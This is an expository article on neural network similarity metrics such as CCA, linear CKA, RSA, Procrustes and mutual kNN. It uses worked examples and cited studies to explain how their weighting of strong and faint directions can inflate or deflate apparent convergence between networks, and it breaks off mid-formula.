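# How representational similarity metrics can make neural networks look more alike than they are

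## What similarity scores measure and why they are used as evidence of convergence

Representational similarity metrics are formulas that compare the inner workings of two neural networks. A neural network passes each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer is made up of neurons, each of which produces one number per input, called its activation. Researchers run the same inputs through both networks, record the activations of one layer in each, and reduce the two sets of numbers to a single score. For most metrics, the score runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same, apart from differences that the metric ignores). Neuroscientists use some of these metrics to compare brain areas, people and species. Machine learning researchers use them to track how layers change during training and to compare networks of different sizes and designs.

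Networks that different teams build for different purposes and train on different data often score as similar, and larger networks often score as more similar than small ones. In recent years, some researchers have concluded from these scores that networks are converging on one way of representing the world. Whether the scores support that conclusion depends on what each formula computes and what it leaves out.

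### Representations, and why neurons do not pair up

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity metrics, defines a representation as a matrix with one row for each of the n inputs and one column for each of the d neurons in the layer. The matrix is X for network A and Y for network B. Their rows must correspond to the same inputs in the same order, but the layers can differ in width.

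Comparing two layers column by column fails because the order of the neurons, and therefore of the columns, is arbitrary. If you swap two neurons in a layer, together with the weights that connect them to the layers before and after, the network computes exactly what it did before. Nothing makes two training runs that start from different random weights put the same feature in the same column.

A feature can be spread across several neurons, which is a harder problem than reordering because searching for the best pairing of neurons may not solve it. Suppose network A has one neuron that tracks an object's height and another that tracks its width, while network B has one neuron for height plus width and another for height minus width. The next layer of B can recover both quantities by adding and subtracting. Yet if height and width vary independently and by equal amounts, each neuron in B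 correlates with each neuron in A at only 0.71 in absolute value, so no pairing does better. Something similar happens in real networks. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes early experiments in which independently trained networks developed clusters of neurons with overlapping functions, a partial correspondence between groups of neurons rather than individual ones.

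A usable score therefore has to stay the same when the neurons are reordered, and most researchers want it to stay the same under rotation too, which covers the height-and-width case (up to a change of scale). The changes that don't affect a score are called its invariances. As Klabunde and colleagues explain, a metric can't distinguish two representations that differ only by these changes.

Some researchers have argued that a similarity score should ignore any invertible linear map applied to the activations, meaning any combination of rotating, stretching and shearing that loses no information. They reason that the next layer can undo such a change. That layer begins by multiplying the activations by a weight matrix, so if the activations change from X to XA, changing the weights from W to A⁻¹W keeps the output the same.

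Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a similarity score should not be invariant to every invertible linear transformation. They proved that a score with this invariance gives the same result for every full-rank representation when the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and some convolutional layers have more neurons than their training set has examples. Training is also sensitive to stretching, because gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error, learns first along the directions in which the data vary most. The relative size of directions also appears to carry information. When they trained two networks of the same design from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the two largest principal components of an intermediate layer looked much alike.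 They concluded that a score should ignore rotation, reflection and uniform changes of scale, but register uneven stretching.

### Five scores

Below, X and Y are centered, meaning that each column has had its mean subtracted, which removes any constant shift. The symbol ‖·‖ stands for the size of a matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** looks for a weighted sum of A's neurons and a weighted sum of B's neurons whose values across the inputs correlate as strongly as possible. That correlation is ρ₁. It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and gets ρ₂, and so on until it has used up the p neurons of the narrower layer. The usual score is the average:

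CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

Because the weights are free, CCA disregards every invertible linear map. Two variants, SVCCA and PWCCA, truncate or weight the directions before averaging.

**Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA)** starts from pairs of inputs. The Gram matrix XXᵀ is an n-by-n table of inner products, in which a large positive entry means that two inputs push the layer's activations in the same direction. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two networks' Gram matrices, read as long lists of numbers:

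CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The second form compares neurons instead of inputs. It adds up the squared inner product of every neuron in A with every neuron in B. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA as a tool for comparing networks, based their argument on the two forms being equal. Rotating a representation doesn't change the score, because it preserves the inner products between inputs. Scaling a representation uniformly doesn't change the score either, because the scale factor cancels in the fraction, but stretching it more in some directions than others does.

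**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** came from neuroscience, where the things under comparison may have no units in common at all. For each network one makes a table of how dissimilar every pair of inputs is, and then correlates the two tables:

RSA = correlation of D_A(i, j) with D_B(i, j), over all pairs of inputs i < j

RSA can be computed with different measures of dissimilarity and correlation, and its invariances depend on the choice. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance and Pearson correlation, the score stays the same when a network's activations are shifted, rotated or uniformly scaled. Many studies instead define dissimilarity as one minus the correlation between two inputs' activation patterns. Rotation can then change the score, because it can change each input's average over neurons, which the correlation subtracts.

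**Procrustes distance** rotates one representation onto the other as well as possible and measures what is left over:

distance = min over rotations Q of ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2s)

Here Q may include reflections, and s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which are the amounts by which that matrix stretches its principal directions. If X and Y are first scaled to size 1, the distance depends only on the normalised overlap s / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖), which runs from 0 to 1, as CCA and linear CKA do. RSA is a correlation and can fall as low as −1. Unlike raw CKA and CCA scores, Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other.

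**Mutual kNN** asks only which inputs are neighbours. For each input i, list the k inputs nearest to it in network A, S_A(i), and the k nearest in network B, S_B(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the lists have in common:

mutual kNN = average over i of |S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k

This score ignores rotation, uniform scaling, and any bending or uneven stretching that leaves the lists of nearest neighbours unchanged. It also ignores the order of neighbours within a list and any relationship between inputs that are far apart. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, chose a score of this kind after CKA had shown them only a very weak trend. They argued that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be critical.

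### One example, five answers

Suppose network A maps four inputs to (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the corners of a square. Network B maps the same inputs to (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), the corners of a rectangle. The second neuron's activations are the same in both networks, and the first neuron's are three times as large in B. Each neuron's activations already have mean zero across the four inputs.

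The first neurons correlate perfectly, as do the second neurons, so the CCA score is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1.00.

For Procrustes, XᵀY has 12 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so s = 16. The sizes are ‖X‖ = √8 and ‖Y‖ = √40, and the normalised overlap is 16 / √320 ≈ 0.89. No rotation improves the overlap, because the square and the rectangle are already aligned and differ only by the stretch.

For linear CKA, the numerator is 12² + 4² = 160. The matrix XᵀX has 4 and 4 on its diagonal, and YᵀY has 36 and 4, so the denominator is √(4² + 4²) · √(36² + 4²) = √32 · √1312 ≈ 204.9. The score is about 0.78.

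RSA needs the six distances between the four points, which come in three kinds.

| Pairs of inputs | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs that differ in the first neuron only | 2 | 6 |
| Two pairs that differ in the second neuron only | 2 | 2 |
| Two diagonal pairs | 2.83 | 6.32 |

The mean distance is 2.28 in A and 4.77 in B. Relative to those means the three kinds of pair stand at −0.28, −0.28 and +0.55 in A, and at +1.23, −2.77 and +1.55 in B. Multiplying the matching deviations and adding gives 1.28. Dividing by the root of the product of the summed squares, √(0.458 × 11.60) ≈ 2.30, gives a correlation of about 0.56. (Each kind occurs twice, which cancels.)

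Mutual kNN with k = 2 gives 1.00, because in both networks every corner's two nearest neighbours are the corners that share a side with it. With k = 1 the score would depend on the tie-breaking rule, since each corner of the square has two equally near neighbours.

| Score | Value | Changes that leave the score the same |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1.00 | shifts and every invertible linear map |
| Mutual kNN (k = 2) | 1.00 | anything that preserves the neighbour lists |
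| Procrustes overlap, normalised | 0.89 | shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling |
| Linear CKA | 0.78 | shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling |
| RSA (Euclidean, Pearson) | 0.56 | shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling |

The differences among these scores all come from a single stretch. In this example, CCA, Procrustes and CKA each reduce to the cosine between two short lists, one per shape, with one entry per direction. The square's list is (1, 1). The rectangle's list is also (1, 1) under CCA, which first rescales every direction to the same size. It is (3, 1) under Procrustes, which uses the spread of the points along each direction, and (9, 1) under CKA, which squares that spread, so the same stretch lowers the CKA score more. RSA gives a lower score still because Pearson correlation compares the distances between points only after subtracting their average.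 The square's remaining pattern is that diagonals are longer than sides, which only partly matches the rectangle's, where mostly one pair of sides is much shorter than every other distance. With a rank correlation instead of Pearson, also a common choice, the RSA score for the same four points rises to 0.87.

Procrustes, CKA and this form of RSA ignore the same listed changes, yet they return 0.89, 0.78 and 0.56. We can tell from a score's invariances which pairs of networks must score as identical, but we learn little about how fast the score falls once the networks differ in other ways. So a score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning across metrics. None of the five scores is wrong, but 1.00, which correctly indicates that the next layer could extract the same information from both networks, is misleading if the question is whether both networks give the two features the same prominence.

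### The hypotheses that the scores support

The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues, is that neural networks with different training objectives, different data and even different types of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They treat an image and its caption as two projections of the same world, so they expect a network that learns enough about images and one that learns enough about text to both end up modelling that world, and so to resemble each other. They suggest that networks converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, bigger networks are better at finding the best solution, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove that, in an idealised world, one family of learning methods arrives at the same table of similarities from any type of data. The proof requires each type of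 data to preserve all the information in the underlying events, which they acknowledge real pictures and sentences do not. Their main evidence is that the mutual kNN score between language models and vision models rises as the language models get better.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is older and broader. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, set it out in an interview for *15* (2022), an episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP. It claims that the physical world contains abstractions on which many kinds of minds, or of agents under selection pressure, will converge, that these are mostly the abstractions humans use, and that they consist mostly of the information about a thing that is still relevant far away from it. For example, a water bottle has an astronomical number of particles, but someone across the room needs only the six numbers that describe its position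 and orientation. If the hypothesis is true, Wentworth expects that people with the right mathematics could look inside a neural network and find representations of such abstractions. He does not think good performance alone guarantees this, because a system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and have what looks like noise in between. Matching behaviour therefore cannot establish that networks have converged on the same abstractions, so one has to compare their internal representations, and similarity scores are used for this.

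Using similarity scores as evidence for either hypothesis takes two inferences: that networks with high or rising scores share structure, and that networks that share structure also share concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make both within a few lines of *Natural Latents*. They cite Huh and colleagues, together with successes in grafting and merging networks, as a sign that modern networks "largely converge on common internal representations". They then combine this with evidence from human language and from human-interpretable structure in networks, and conclude that there is "ample empirical evidence" that internal concepts converge. Lu and colleagues more tentatively suggest in their survey, based on a body of similarity results, that large models may approximate abstractions that do not depend on the type of data.

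The theorem that Wentworth and Lorell go on to prove does not depend on similarity scores. It concerns two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables. One agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other's, whatever variable the other uses to explain how the two parts depend on each other, if and only if it meets two conditions. The two parts must be independent given the variable, and either part alone must be enough to work out the variable's value. Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. It can be worked out from any chunk of the gas, and distant chunks are independent once it is known. If every published similarity score turned out to be an artefact, the premise that networks normally converge in practice would lose support, but there is other evidence for it.

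The theorem also gives a clear idea of what a shared concept might be, but a similarity score measures something else. In the four-point example, each network's activations are an exact function of the other's, so translation between them is perfect, yet CKA is 0.78 and RSA is 0.56. Conversely, mutual kNN can be perfect whatever the finer arrangement of the points, if k is large enough that the neighbour lists include nearly all of them.

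Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object to the second step, from shared structure to shared concepts. They draw on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about mental content. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when someone sees a horse in bad light. The state could stand for dogs, with occasional errors, or for dogs-or-badly-lit-horses, and its correlations with the world fit both readings. Landau and Keren argue that comparing tables of similarities has the same problem, because two networks may organise inputs in the same way without this settling what their internal states are about. They think the evidence fits a weaker claim equally well, that models with large training sets develop similar useful structures. Going beyond that claim would require showing what role a given state plays in the network's success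 and failure at tasks. The objection would hold even if every score were perfectly reliable. It is strongest against the claim that networks are recovering reality itself, and weaker against the hope of translating between networks, since a dependable mapping might be enough for that without any theory of content.

### Inflated and deflated scores, high and rising scores

The first step, from score to structure, can go wrong in two ways. A score is inflated when it is higher than the networks' shared structure justifies, which produces false convergence, and deflated when it is lower, which produces hidden convergence. Only inflation can make unrelated networks look alike. Kornblith and colleagues proved that, in the extreme case where there are as many neurons as inputs, CCA gives a perfect score to any two full-rank representations, even random ones. Deflation biases the evidence against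 the hypotheses. If two networks hold the same features at different strengths, as the square and the rectangle do, a low CKA understates what they have in common.

Whether a similarity score is inflated or deflated depends partly on what one means by shared structure, so it helps to define that before interpreting the score. Comparing the networks' outputs provides a partial check. Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. So if two networks behave clearly differently but score as nearly identical at every layer, the metric has failed to capture some difference between them. The check is only partial because networks can behave alike with quite different internal representations.

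The Platonic hypothesis predicts that more capable networks resemble each other more, so testing it requires checking whether scores rise with capability, not just whether they are high. Inflation that raised every score equally could not produce this trend, but inflation that grows with network size could, because more capable networks tend to be larger. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that several metrics are inflated in this way, because wider layers raise the score that unrelated representations get by chance and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. They therefore call a raw score uninterpretable without a baseline.

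Similarity scores can also show a real upward trend while staying low. Huh and colleagues compare language and vision models and find that the mutual kNN score rises steadily with the quality of the language model, but reaches only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences still to be explained.

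## How each score weights strong and faint directions

In the example of the square and the rectangle, stretching one of two directions threefold lowered linear CKA to 0.78 and left CCA at 1.00. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of directions, but a few usually account for most of the variation in the activations. As a result, how a score weights each direction can determine whether two networks look nearly identical or almost unrelated.

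### Linear CKA in principal components

A layer's principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Each component has a variance, and each input has a position along it. Write λᵢ for the variance of component i in network A, μⱼ for the variance of component j in network B, and rᵢⱼ for the correlation across inputs between positions along the two. Kornblith and colleagues showed that linear CKA can then take this form:

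CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

The numerator sums the contributions of every pairing of a component in A with a component in B. Each pair contributes its squared correlation multiplied by both variances. The denominator only keeps the result between 0 and 1. A perfectly correlated pair whose components both have variance 100 therefore counts 10,000 times as much as one whose components both have variance 1.

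For CCA, the matching formula uses the average of the squared canonical correlations, a common alternative to the plain average:

mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ² / p

Here p is again the width of the narrower layer. The formula no longer includes the variances, so a direction along which the activations barely vary counts as much as the one along which they vary most.

Procrustes falls between the two. If each component in A correlates with at most one component in B, the normalised overlap weights each matching pair by the product of its two standard deviations, so the pair with variance 100 counts 100 times as much as the pair with variance 1.

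### One strong direction and 99 faint ones

Suppose networks A and B each have 100 directions. They share one direction, which has variance 100, and each input has the same position along it in both networks. The other 99 directions in each network have variance 1 each, and none of those in A correlates with any of those in B. We assume an unlimited number of inputs, because unrelated directions correlate a little by chance in a small sample.

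For linear CKA, only one pair of directions contributes to the numerator, so the numerator is 100 × 100 = 10,000. The squared variances in each network sum to 100² + 99 × 1² = 10,099, which is also the denominator, so the score is 10,000 / 10,099 ≈ 0.99.

For Procrustes, the shared direction contributes √100 × √100 = 100, and the total variance of each network is 100 + 99 = 199, so the normalised overlap is 100 / 199 ≈ 0.50.

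For CCA, one squared correlation is 1 and 99 are 0, so the mean is 0.01.

The networks share 1% of their directions and about 50% of their variance. CKA is 0.99, far above both figures, because it squares the variances before comparing them. This score overstates how much of the two representations matches. RSA is also 0.99 if the positions along each direction follow a bell curve and the dissimilarity is squared Euclidean distance.

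If the shared direction had variance 10 instead of 100, CKA would be 100 / 199 ≈ 0.50. So CKA can double when one shared direction grows stronger, even though the networks still share one direction out of 100. If larger networks concentrated more of their variance in a few shared directions, CKA between them would rise with size even if they shared no more features than small ones do.

CKA can also be much too low. Suppose that A and B share all 99 faint directions, but each has a strong direction of its own with variance 100. CKA is now 99 / 10,099 ≈ 0.01, mean squared CCA is 0.99, and the Procrustes overlap is again about 0.50. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, faced this problem when they tried to train networks to solve a task in a new way by penalising them for resembling an earlier network. They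 point out that under a CKA or RSA penalty, a network could keep the old solution in part of its activity and fill the rest with strong activity unrelated to the task. Making the unrelated activity stronger would bring both scores arbitrarily close to 0. CCA would not fall in this way, because the old solution would still be present in the network's activity.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice of metric matters little when the task is hard enough. They prove that if two sufficiently minimal networks solve such a task and match, up to a linear map, in two adjacent layers, then the neurons used for the task match one for one. For networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, the theorem allows each matched neuron a different scale. Uneven scaling lowered CKA for the square and the rectangle, so two networks could meet the theorem's conditions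 and still get a low CKA score.

Some scores fall between CCA and linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues describe a family of them, based on a regularised form of CCA, that replaces each variance λ with λ / (λ + κ), where κ is a chosen constant. With κ at 0 every direction counts equally, as in CCA, and as κ grows the score approaches linear CKA. In the first example above, κ = 1 gives 0.04, κ = 10 gives 0.50 and κ = 100 gives 0.96. Kornblith and colleagues advise against this family for exploratory work, partly because having to choose κ makes the meaning of similarity more ambiguous. But CCA and linear CKA are the two ends of this family, so choosing either one also means choosing κ.

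### How few components decide CKA in practice

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, compared each layer of several language models with its neighbours. In the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, CKA dropped sharply at certain depths and stayed high elsewhere. To find out which components were responsible, they computed CCA on the top few components alone. The first component hardly changed from layer to layer. CCA on the top three followed the CKA curve closely, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.95 on four of five datasets. On the fifth, the correlation was 0.41, and adding a fourth component raised it to 0.79. With the top ten components, CCA no longer resembled the CKA curve. Each layer of this model has 4,096 neurons, so the changes in CKA depended on a very small part of each representation.

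In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) instead searched directly for data that score well. They started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to a target, such as a recording of neurons in a monkey's brain. As the score rose, they checked which of the target's components the noise had taken on, and whether a decoder could read from it what the monkey was seeing or doing. For one of their five recordings, data with a CKA close to 1 still held less of this information than the recording did.

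Cloos and colleagues traced the problem to faint components using a simple target with two components of unequal variance. As the score rose, the noise took on the stronger component first under both CKA and Procrustes. It took on the weaker one only when the score was already very high under CKA, but much earlier under Procrustes. This is because CKA penalises a missing weak component less. If the target's components have variances 10 and 1, data that lack the second entirely still get a CKA of 0.995, compared with a Procrustes overlap of 0.95. The experiments measured Procrustes as an angle rather than an overlap, which spreads out values near the top of the scale, but converting CKA to an angle as well did not remove the neglect of the weaker component. The researchers also optimised the two scores jointly on one dataset, where a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not vice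 versa.

In brain data, the effect can be modest. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of how people perceive scenes, checked its RSA results by recomputing them with CKA. CKA gave higher alignment than RSA for a higher-level visual region, where a few components tend to dominate, and lower alignment for early visual cortex, whose activity has finer-grained structure spread over many dimensions. But the two scores correlated at 0.91 across brain regions, and the main pattern of results held. The weighting matters most when a conclusion depends on comparing systems whose variance is distributed differently.

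### Why CCA saturates, and what SVCCA and PWCCA repair

Weighting all directions equally keeps a few strong ones from dominating the score, but it has other defects. The most serious is saturation, where CCA automatically gives a perfect score once the layers have as many neurons as there are inputs.

With only two inputs, any two neurons correlate perfectly, positively or negatively, whatever they encode, because centring a neuron's activations always gives a pair such as (3, −3) or (−5, 5). With n inputs, the activity along a direction is a list of n numbers. If a layer has n neurons with linearly independent activations, some weighted sum of them will reproduce any such list, just as n independent linear equations in n unknowns always have a solution. CCA can choose any weights, so it can reproduce every direction in B from the neurons in A, and every correlation is 1. Linear CKA has no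 free weights and so doesn't saturate in this way, although its chance level also rises with width.

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) deals with the problem by removing faint directions before applying CCA. It keeps just enough principal components to account for 99% of a layer's variance, which usually leaves fewer directions for CCA to fit. Raghu and colleagues also wanted to exclude faint directions because they regarded many of them as "primarily noise". In their example, representation A has 50 dimensions. Representations B and C each contain those 50 and another 150, which are noise in B and useful features in C. Plain CCA returns the same correlations for A with B as for A with C. Removing faint directions first can separate the two cases if the noise is faint and the useful features are not.

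SVCCA's result depends heavily on the threshold. In the example with one strong shared direction, that direction accounts for slightly more than half of the variance. With a 50% threshold, SVCCA keeps only that direction and returns 1.0. With a 99% threshold, it keeps 99 directions, only one of which matches, and returns about 0.01. The result also depends on whether the threshold applies to the sum of variances or, as in the appendix to the SVCCA paper, to the sum of singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. With a 50% threshold on singular values, SVCCA would keep 46 directions and return 0.02.

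PWCCA replaces the cutoff with gradual weights. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, objected that a plain average treats every canonical direction as equally important, which will usually understate how similar two networks are. Their weighted version is

PWCCA = (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … + αₚρₚ) / (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₚ)

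where ρᵢ is the i-th canonical correlation and αᵢ measures how much of the layer's activity the i-th canonical direction accounts for. To get αᵢ, they take the inner product of that direction with each neuron's activations and add up the absolute values. They tested the score on synthetic networks that had some dimensions in common and others filled with unrelated noise. As the share of noise dimensions grew, the plain average fell steeply, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA stayed nearly level.

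PWCCA takes its weights from only one of the two networks, so swapping the networks can change the score. It can also still saturate, because if every correlation is 1, the weighted average is 1 as well. Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring the correlations and the inner products turns PWCCA into the R² of an ordinary linear regression, the share of one network's variance that the other can predict.

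The table below compares the scores for the two examples. The PWCCA figures assume that each direction is spread over many neurons.

| Score | Weight of a matching pair of directions | One strong direction shared, 99 faint ones not | 99 faint directions shared, one strong one not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | equal | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | equal, after the cutoff | 0.01 | about 0.98 |
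| SVCCA, 50% of variance | equal, after the cutoff | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| PWCCA | roughly the standard deviation in one network | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Linear regression (R²) | variance in the predicted network | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Procrustes overlap | product of the standard deviations | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | product of the variances | 0.99 | 0.01 |

### Two tests on BERT

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested which of these weightings gives sensible answers for BERT, a language model whose base version has 12 layers of 768 neurons. They devised two tests from intuition. A score should rate networks that differ only in their random starting weights (their seed) as similar, and it should rate a representation that has lost important components as different from the original.

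The first test used pairs of BERT models trained from different seeds and compared every layer of one model with every layer of both. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of the first model was further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer of its own network, including the first and the last, so changing the seed had a larger effect than changing the layer. CKA did much better, placing the two seventh layers closer together than layer 7 and layers 4 or 10 of the same model. Procrustes was in between. Under it, two layers of the same model were further apart than the same layer in two models once they were separated by four or five layers.

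In the second test they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the faintest. At each stage they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses only the layer's activations, to judge whether a film review was positive or negative. With all the components in place, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a deletion as detectable once the damaged layer's distance from the original, as measured by the score, exceeded the distance between two networks with different seeds.

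| Score | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

When the CKA score first changed detectably, only about 23 of the 768 components were left and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. CKA is therefore too high here, since a representation that has lost much of its usable information scores as closer to the original than one from a second training run would. PWCCA tends to be too low, at least if networks that differ only by seed really are similar.

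Ding and colleagues attribute both failures to how the scores weight components. A new seed changes mainly the unimportant components, while successive layers of one network tend to preserve them. A score that gives these components too much weight will make layers of one network look alike and separately trained networks look different. CKA has the opposite fault, because the largest components dominate it. For two representations with the same directions but different strengths, Procrustes distance reduces to the squared differences between the strengths. They consider this the most reasonable of the three formulas.

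The deletion test makes CKA look insensitive because it removes the faintest components first. When *Geometric Stability* (2026) deleted the strongest components of synthetic representations first, CKA and Procrustes both changed substantially, and after 30 deletions a version of CKA corrected for sampling bias was close to zero or negative. The seed test also rests on an assumption that Ding and colleagues later qualified, because some differences between seeds in their larger benchmark corresponded to differences in behaviour.

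### Are the faint directions noise?

If faint directions carry only noise, CKA should ignore them, and a high score between networks that share only their strong components isn't meaningfully inflated. Several experiments support this view.

Raghu and colleagues trained two image classifiers from different seeds and used SVCCA to find the directions in a 512-neuron layer that matched best between the two networks. When they restricted the layer's output to the best 25 of these directions, without retraining, the network classified images almost as accurately as before. This is evidence for giving some directions more weight than others. It is also evidence that the networks had converged, since the directions they shared were nearly enough to do the whole task.

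Morcos and colleagues followed layers during training and found that many canonical directions kept changing long after the network's performance had settled. The 100 directions that stabilised earliest stayed stable, while the 100 least stable soon lost their correlation with the layer. They concluded that the unstable directions were probably noise. Their result shows that a network can perform well without these directions settling, but the drifting directions could still carry useful information.

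Kornblith and colleagues proposed that, given two networks of the same design trained from different seeds, a good score should match each layer to its counterpart. On ten-layer image classifiers, linear CKA matched the right layer 99.3% of the time, while the versions of CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA they tried did so between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. No SVCCA threshold they tried revealed the layers' order. These results may be weaker evidence for weighting by variance than they appear, because image classifiers of this kind have very wide early layers, and CCA's tendency to saturate could explain part of the failure. They repeated the test on Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with 75,804 words and word fragments as inputs, far more than the number of neurons in a layer. Every score passed this test, and the CCA family did better than linear CKA at several points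 in the network.

Rescaling every direction to the same variance, as CCA does implicitly, also amplifies any noise. *Geometric Stability* split a representation's features into two halves and measured the agreement between the input similarities computed from each half. Agreement fell from 0.98 to 0.50 after rescaling.

In the deletion test on BERT, however, removing the faintest 55% of components lowered the probe's accuracy by five percentage points, so those components can't have been pure noise. This result may conflict with that of the image classifier, which needed only 25 directions, because the two experiments measured usefulness differently. Raghu and colleagues measured accuracy on the ten-way classification task they had trained the network to do, while Ding and colleagues used a task BERT hadn't been trained for. Directions that a network doesn't need for a narrow training task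 may hold information that matters for other tasks, and claims that networks converge on a general model of the world concern more than one task.

Kornblith and colleagues found a similar limit when they examined which directions produced the high CKA between their image classifiers. Two networks with different seeds agreed on the strongest components and diverged on the rest. In the last layer before the output, which had 64 neurons, the networks agreed on about ten directions, the same as the number of image categories. In a related set of networks, the researchers got similar CKA values when they compared images within each category separately, so there was some agreement beyond how to separate the ten categories.

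### Simple features take up more variance

Weighting by variance makes sense if more important features account for more of the variance in a network's representations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested this by training networks on features that were equally important by design. In the simplest experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, the network reported both perfectly on new data.

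Nevertheless, in the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network reported the easy feature perfectly but could only guess at the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better. They also pushed the activations along the direction for the hard feature, which reversed the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the easy one, confirming that the network used the low-variance signal.

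Part of the gap came from the order of learning. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still took up more variance. Another part seems to come from the many ways a network can encode a complicated function. Other properties unrelated to a feature's role also affected how much variance it took up. A feature present in only 10% of the training examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half. In Transformers that gave their answers in sequence, features earlier in the sequence tended to take up more variance.

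The bias towards simple features isn't universal. ResNets, which have skip connections that let information bypass some layers, favoured shape, the slowest feature to learn. Image classifiers without these connections gave the most variance to colour, the easiest. In the small networks, a common training method that combines the Adam optimiser with moderate dropout (switching off random neurons) eventually produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. The tasks were also artificial. Lampinen and colleagues cite a concurrent study of a ResNet trained on a large collection of photographs, in which simpler features tended to be more important to the network's decisions. Variance may therefore follow importance somewhat better in ordinary networks than it did in these experiments.

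To test how the bias affects similarity scores, researchers trained many small networks, each on a different pair of features, and compared them with RSA. An ideal score would be highest for networks that compute the same features. But two networks that both computed a pair of hard features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two activation patterns, gave similar results.

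The scores were too low for some networks that did the same thing and too high for some that did different things. Linear CKA can fail in the same way, because it gives even more weight to high-variance features than the Euclidean distances in this test do. If most networks learn the same simple features, and those features account for most of the variance in each network, CKA between them will be high whether or not they share the complicated ones.

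## How a few extreme inputs or a displaced cluster change the score

A direction in a layer can have high variance because many inputs differ along it, or because a handful of inputs lie very far from the rest. Linear CKA does not distinguish between these cases, so a few inputs can determine the score of a comparison that uses thousands. These inputs tend to lower the score if they are extreme in only one of the two networks, and to raise it if they are extreme in both.

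### Moving some inputs and leaving the rest

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when the inputs are extreme in only one network. They take a centered representation X, make a copy, and move some of the inputs in the copy a distance c, all in the same direction. The other inputs, a subset S that makes up a share ρ of the total, stay where they were. As c grows without limit, the linear CKA between X and the copy tends to

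ρ / (1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) × √PR

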